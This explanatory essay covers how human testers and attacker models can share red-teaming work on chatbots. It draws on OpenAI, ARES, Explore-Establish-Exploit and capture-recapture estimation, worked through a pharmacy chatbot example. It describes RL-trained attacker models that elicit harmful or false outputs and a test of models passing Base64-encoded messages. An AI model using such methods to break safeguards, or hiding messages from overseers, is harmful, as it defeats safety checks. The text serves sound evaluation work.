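Developers who have both human testers and an attacker model can pass work between them. In AdaTest, this happens every minute or so, as a model suggests tests and a person chooses among them. People and models can also work separately for days and then exchange what they have found. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes issues, examples of those issues, and attacks that cause them. For a pharmacy's chatbot, wrong doses for children would be an issue, too much ibuprofen for a toddler would be an example, and a message that gets the chatbot to recommend that dose would be an attack. OpenAI says that people can find all three, and that automation helps mainly by producing many more examples and attacks.

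### A person finds a failure and a model varies it

When OpenAI tested the image generator DALL-E 3, human testers found weaknesses in several areas, including images that could spread misinformation. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI then had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on some of the testers' own. A language model turned each user's request into a prompt for DALL-E 3, and a GPT-4 classifier checked whether the language model refused bad requests or changed them enough. OpenAI could then rerun the test on later versions with little effort.

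Sometimes human testers contribute a question to investigate instead of a prompt. For example, testers noticed that GPT-4 could read and write text in encodings such as Base64, which disguises words as strings of letters and digits. OpenAI then built tests to check whether one model could encode a message and another could decode it.

Suppose a pharmacist discovers that the chatbot recommends too high a dose when a parent gives a child's weight in pounds. The work could continue like this:

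1. The pharmacist saves the conversation and writes down the correct answer.
2. A model writes 200 variants that change the drug, the child's age, the unit of weight and the parent's tone.
3. The pharmacist checks a sample, because a different drug or age can change the correct answer.
4. The chatbot answers every variant, and a judge compares its answers with the correct doses.
5. The pharmacist compares the failure rates. If 30 of the 100 questions in pounds fail and only one of the 100 in kilograms does, the chatbot is probably converting the weight wrongly.
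6. The developers fix the problem using some of the variants and test the fix on the others, in case the chatbot has only learned the wording.

A human attack can be useful even if it no longer works. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) started from a public collection of human red teamers' attempts. The old prompts were unlikely to succeed, but their writers had pursued many different goals. The researchers used a language model to turn each attempt into a goal and a criterion for success, then trained their attacker model on these.

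The criteria had to be specific. For a question about how to embezzle money, the criterion required a detailed explanation of embezzlement, not of crime in general. The reward was the average of two scores, one for meeting the specific criterion and one from a general moderation model.

Models seem well suited to refining a person's idea, as GPT-Red did with fake reasoning notes that contest entrants had already tried. But the variants a model writes can stop causing the original failure, as most of Redwood's GPT-3 paraphrases did. OpenAI warns that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or produce new ones that don't work.

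### A model scans widely and a person investigates

The work can also start with the attacker model, which might write 10,000 questions on many subjects for the pharmacy's chatbot. A judge scores the replies, and a program groups similar suspected failures. The pharmacist reads a few from each group, decides whether they are real and serious, and then questions the chatbot directly to find out how far the problem extends. Ahmad and colleagues hope automation will direct people's time to the most valuable areas and reduce how much disturbing material they have to read.

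*Beyond manual red teaming* (Clarke, 2026) describes ARES, a tool that the AI company Faculty built with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. A specialist enters a topic, and the software writes opening questions, plays a user in conversation with the target model and rates each conversation on scales such as accuracy and level of detail. It then uses the ratings to write the next batch of questions. The specialist can sort the conversations by score, open one and take over at any message.

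Seven biology specialists tried ARES on two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each specialist had one session with ARES and one with an ordinary chat window, in varying order. They produced hundreds of conversations with ARES and a median of five per session by hand, though some manual conversations ran to 50 messages. Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the differences were statistically significant. The most consistent difference was in how willing the models were to help with something dangerous.

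The number of conversations alone could explain much of ARES's advantage over a specialist. Sampling hundreds of conversations will turn up worse ones than holding five, even if every conversation is equally likely to go wrong. Being able to run that many is a real benefit of the tool, but it doesn't show that its questions are better than a specialist's. Clarke also acknowledges that the evaluation setup might have raised the scores, and ARES does not yet measure how much of a topic it has covered.

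The specialists still preferred to work by hand when a line of questioning needed creativity or fine judgment, and their trust in the automatic scores was mixed. Clarke concludes that analyzing conversations, rather than producing them, is now the limiting factor.

Sorting by score also hides errors the automatic rater doesn't recognize. The pharmacy can check for these by reading some of the conversations that passed. Suppose the rater flags 50 of 1,000 conversations, and a pharmacist reads a random 60 of the other 950. If two of the 60 contain errors, then probably about 32 of the 950 do (950 × 2 / 60).

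### A person defines the failure and a model searches for it

Both of these approaches need some way to recognize a failure. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) starts without one. They argue that if a program can already identify a failure efficiently, red teaming adds little, because developers could use it to filter the model's training data or outputs. This slightly overstates the case, because a filter that blocks wrong doses leaves the parent without an answer, and the developer would still want to know which questions cause the errors. But many teams have only a vague idea of what they are looking for, and Casper and colleagues offer them a three-stage method.

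- **Explore.** The team samples the target model's ordinary outputs and sorts them into clusters, using the model's own internal representation of each text. It then draws equally from every cluster, so that common kinds of output don't crowd out rare ones.
- **Establish.** People read the sample, decide what categories it needs and label it. The team trains classifiers on the labels.
- **Exploit.** Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model to write prompts whose outputs the classifiers count as failures. The attacker earns an extra reward when the prompts in a batch differ from one another.

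The researchers first tried this on GPT-2-xl, an early language model, using an existing toxicity classifier in place of human labelers. They sampled 80,000 sentences, and the classifier labeled fewer than 1% as toxic. After training, the attacker's prompts produced outputs that the classifier labeled toxic 31% of the time on average. Without the reward for variety, the attacker wrote prompts made up almost entirely of the words "would" and "you," and none produced a toxic output.

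The second experiment used real people and looked for false statements by a version of GPT-3. The team collected 20,000 statements, mostly by prompting the model for interesting facts, and two people labeled each one. The researchers wanted statements that were obviously false, so the labelers judged by common knowledge. But many statements, such as "Rainforests are amazing places," were neither true nor false in this sense, so the team added a third label for them. Overall, 60% of the statements counted as true, 22% as false and 18% as neither. The two labelers gave the same label to 60.5% of the statements and directly contradicted each other on 11.7%.

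Classifiers trained on these labels marked as false 30% of the original statements and 74% of the outputs that the attacker's prompts produced. Most of the prompts were about Republicans, Democrats, Barack Obama or Russia. The labeled data contained very few political statements, so Casper and colleagues infer that the classifiers had generalized and learned that GPT-3's political claims were often false.

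The evidence for this is weak. The classifiers that produced the 74% figure had also rewarded the attacker, and they recognized only 44% of the false statements in a validation set. Many of the published outputs are garbled fragments that are hard to call true or false. The GPT-2-xl result is more convincing because the stand-in that measured success was not used to reward the attacker.

For comparison, the team trained another set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims, and repeated the attack. The attacker learned to exploit these classifiers. They marked 95% of the resulting outputs as false, a higher score than before, but the outputs had no apparent tendency to be false. Many were toxic or described violent events without making any factual claim.

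CREAK has no "neither" label and contains no text from the target model, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference caused the problem. Another test kept the 20,000 statements and all three labels but had ChatGPT assign the labels, and that attack failed in the same way. ChatGPT labeled 14% of the statements false, but it gave that label to only about a quarter of the statements that people had labeled false. A current model would probably label much better, and a team could check this by having people label a few hundred of the same statements.

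The reward for variety mattered here too. Without it, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical.

Casper and colleagues had decided in advance to look for toxic text and false statements, so they did not test whether the method can reveal a kind of failure that nobody had in mind. But reading the sample did change their definition. Similarly, a pharmacist who reads 500 ordinary replies about doses might notice that some give the right single dose but leave out the daily maximum. A judge that compared only single doses would have passed those replies.

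### Spending a budget of tests

Suppose the pharmacy can run 1,200 automated tests this week and 800 next week. It has six domains to test and doesn't know which is worst, so it runs 200 tests on each this week. The results are invented.

| Domain | Failures in 200 tests | Failure rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices and opening hours | 12 | 6% | 9.5% |
| Children's doses | 9 | 4.5% | 7.7% |
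| Drug interactions | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| Advice during pregnancy | 2 | 1% | 3.1% |
| Emergency symptoms | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| Prescription records | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |

If the true failure rate were above the upper bound, the tests would find this few failures less than 5% of the time.

The chatbot fails most often on prices and opening hours, but a wrong closing time does little harm. The pharmacy therefore treats children's doses as the worst domain and gives it 500 of next week's tests. At a failure rate of 4.5%, the pharmacy can expect to find about 22 further dosing errors, rather than the six it would expect if it spread all 800 tests evenly. The true number may well be lower, because a domain that stands out in a first round often does so partly by chance.

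The ranking is also uncertain, because if children's doses and drug interactions had the same true failure rate, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as nine to four about 27% of the time. The pharmacy therefore gives drug interactions another 100 tests and keeps the last 200 for questions outside all six domains.

### What zero failures can show

Two domains had no failures in 200 tests. The upper bound for them is the failure rate *p* at which 200 passes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

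**(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1.5%**

If no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. A bound of 1.5% is not very reassuring for emergency symptoms. If 10,000 customers a year describe such symptoms to the chatbot, a 1.5% failure rate would mean 150 bad answers. The pharmacy would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the bound to 0.1%.

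The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the 200 tests were ten rewordings each of 20 questions, they might provide little more information than 20 tests, for which the bound is about 14%. The calculation also assumes that the judge would have noticed a failure.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to questions like those in the sample. If all 200 were single messages in English, it doesn't cover long conversations or customers who mix two languages. Including a few mixed-language questions might not be enough to reveal a problem. If four of the 200 mixed languages and the chatbot failed 20% of such questions, it would still pass all four 41% of the time. The bound is also of little use for judging the risk of deliberate misuse, since an attacker can search for a wording that works and repeat it.

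### Keeping part of the search broad

The pharmacy already knows where it can find dosing errors, but the 200 tests outside the six domains can reveal failures it didn't know to look for. Suppose 5% of those tests mix languages and the chatbot gets 20% of the mixed-language tests wrong. The pharmacy then has an 87% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If it had run every test in the six domains, it might never have seen one.

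Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, show that the number of failures found can be a poor measure of coverage. Their automated search on the open model GPT-OSS-20B found 47 failures across all six of its categories. When they removed the requirement to cover the categories, it still found 44, but in only two of the six. Three human experts with the same number of queries found 12 failures, but these covered five categories.

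Such a requirement, like Rainbow Teaming's grid, covers only what someone has listed, so some of the broad tests should come from customers' real questions or from an attacker model with very open instructions. The pharmacy should also repeat some of its broad tests after every major fix, because a fix can cause new failures elsewhere.

### Estimating the failures that nobody found

If people and an attacker model search separately, researchers can use the overlap between the two sets of results to estimate how many kinds of failure both missed. The method, *capture-recapture*, comes from biology. To estimate the number of frogs in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks and releases them, and later catches a second batch. If many frogs in the second batch have marks, the first batch probably included a large share of the pond's frogs.

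According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after reviewers have read a program or design. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) explains the version for two reviewers. Suppose the pharmacy's testers find 20 types of failure and its attacker model finds 30, with 12 types on both lists.

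| | Model found it | Model missed it |
|---|---|---|
| **People found it** | 12 | 8 |
| **People missed it** | 18 | unknown |

The model found 12 of the people's 20 types, or 60%. If it also found 60% of the types that people missed, its other 18 finds are 60% of 30, which leaves 12 that nobody found. The same result comes from two short formulas:

**estimated total = 20 × 30 / 12 = 50**

**estimated unseen = 8 × 18 / 12 = 12**

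The two searches found 38 different types between them, so the pharmacy has found an estimated 76% of the total. The estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. Chapman's standard correction for small samples gives a total of 49, with a 95% range from the 38 already found to about 61. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated inspections under 48 conditions and concluded that Chapman's version was the best choice for two reviewers.

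The estimate also depends on what counts as one type of failure. Someone has to decide, for example, whether an overdose for a toddler and an overdose for a teenager are the same type. If a stricter reader accepted only 8 of the 12 matches, the estimated total would rise from 50 to 75.

### Shared blind spots and separate hunting grounds

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a failure on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Shared blind spots violate this assumption. If 30 more types of failure occurred only in a language that neither the testers nor the attacker model used, neither side could have found them. The lists and the estimate of 50 would stay the same, but the true total would be 80, and the pharmacy would have missed 42 types instead of 12.

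A milder form of the problem occurs when some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 easy types, which each side finds 80% of the time, and 80 hard types, which each side finds 10% of the time. Each side will find about 24 types, and the two sides will have about 14 in common, mostly easy ones. The estimate will be just over 40, although the true total is 100.

Searching different areas has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too high. Suppose the chatbot has 30 types of medical failure and 40 types of security failure. The people concentrate on medicine and find 18 medical types and two security types. The attacker model concentrates on security and finds two medical types and 28 security types. If three types are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 30 / 3 = 200, almost three times the true total of 70.

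*Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes the same two errors in public health. Researchers will underestimate the hidden population if people on one list are more likely than others to be on the second, and overestimate it if they are less likely.

Capture-recapture estimates from real software reviews tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. El-Emam and Laitenberger cite an earlier study that tested several versions of the method on experimental data with two reviewers and found none suitable. A comparison between one group of people and one attacker model also has only two reviewers. Red-teaming estimates are also likely to be low because both sides often use the same brief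 and the same judge, so neither can report a failure that the judge doesn't recognize.

But people and models can also have quite different strengths, which would raise the estimate. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a model that reviewed code for security flaws matched all of a conventional scanner's findings of SQL injection, a common flaw, but none of its findings about insecure connections. The scanner's vendor ran the study and used the scanner's own findings as the reference list, so the results show that two searches can overlap unevenly, but not which of the two is better.

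A team can reduce this problem by making a separate estimate for each group of similar failures. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, repeats this advice from earlier research, provided that more than one reviewer found some of the failures in each group. In the pharmacy example, suppose one of the three shared types is medical and two are security failures. The separate estimates are 18 × 2 / 1 = 36 and 2 × 28 / 2 = 28, for a total of 64, which is much closer to 70. The improvement is partly luck, because one more shared medical type would have halved the medical estimate.

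You can't tell from two lists alone whether they are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources, and Geer proposes hiring three or more teams to attack the same software independently. The pharmacy could use customer complaints as a third list. If it has found 76% of all failure types, seven or eight of the next ten types that customers report should already be on one of its lists. If only three are, the estimated total rises to 38 × 10 / 3 ≈ 127. This figure may be too high because customers tend to find different failures from those the pharmacy's own searches find, but it would still be a clear reason not to rely on the original estimate.

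Without such a check, a bad estimate can look like a good one. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many actions by AI agents are missing from incomplete logs. When one simulation changed which actions the logs lost, only 19% of the 95% ranges contained the true number, yet the ranges were barely wider than before. Theodoro also notes that others have applied the method to security audits by language models, where dependence between the searches would cause the same problem.

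El-Emam and Laitenberger point out that a rough estimate can still lead to the right decision. If a company repeats any inspection that found less than 57% of the faults, it doesn't matter whether the true share is 67% or 83%. The pharmacy's estimated 76% would pass, but the true share with 30 undetectable types would be 38 out of 80 (47.5%), which would fail. A simple percentage also counts all failures equally, so it is a poor basis for approving a chatbot if one of the unseen types could kill a child.

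### What combining the searches can cost

When people and models share their results early, both may keep searching near the first failures they find. A model that starts from a person's examples will produce similar ones, and a person who reads the model's highest-scoring conversations first may then investigate only their subjects. In Park's study of students, a few said the software's suggestions had narrowed their own writing.

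Something similar may happen when models look for several flaws at once. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B, one of the language models tested, caught 91% of the security flaws in C files that contained one flaw, but only 39% in files that contained nine. The paper compares this to giving up after a few finds. Reading code is different from attacking a chatbot and the models are old, so this result is only a reason to watch for the problem.

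The pharmacy can avoid much of this by having the two sides search separately and exchange results afterwards. Capture-recapture requires this anyway, because if the testers see the model's list while they work, the overlap no longer shows what they would have found without it. Searching separately does duplicate effort, and in the example with 20 and 30 types, both sides spent time on the same 12. Some duplication is worthwhile, since the estimate depends on it and two independent reports of a failure are more convincing than one. After the first round, a shared log that groups reports by cause can keep people from investigating the same problem again.

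Checking the reports can take more time than any duplication. Snyk (2026) had language models scan the same code five times with identical instructions. Of the 161 findings that were not on the scanner's reference list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 appeared in all five. A finding that appears once may still be real, so a team that repeats every scan and discards whatever doesn't recur may discard real failures. For example, a dosing error that occurs in 5% of a chatbot's replies would usually not recur in five more attempts.

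Suppose the pharmacy's attacker model produces 600 flagged replies and a pharmacist needs five minutes to check each one, so checking them all takes 50 hours. If a program sorts the replies into 40 clusters of 15 and the pharmacist reads three from each, checking takes ten hours. But if one of the 15 replies in a cluster has a different and more serious cause, the pharmacist has an 80% chance of missing it. For children's doses, where one such reply could be fatal, the pharmacist should probably read them all.
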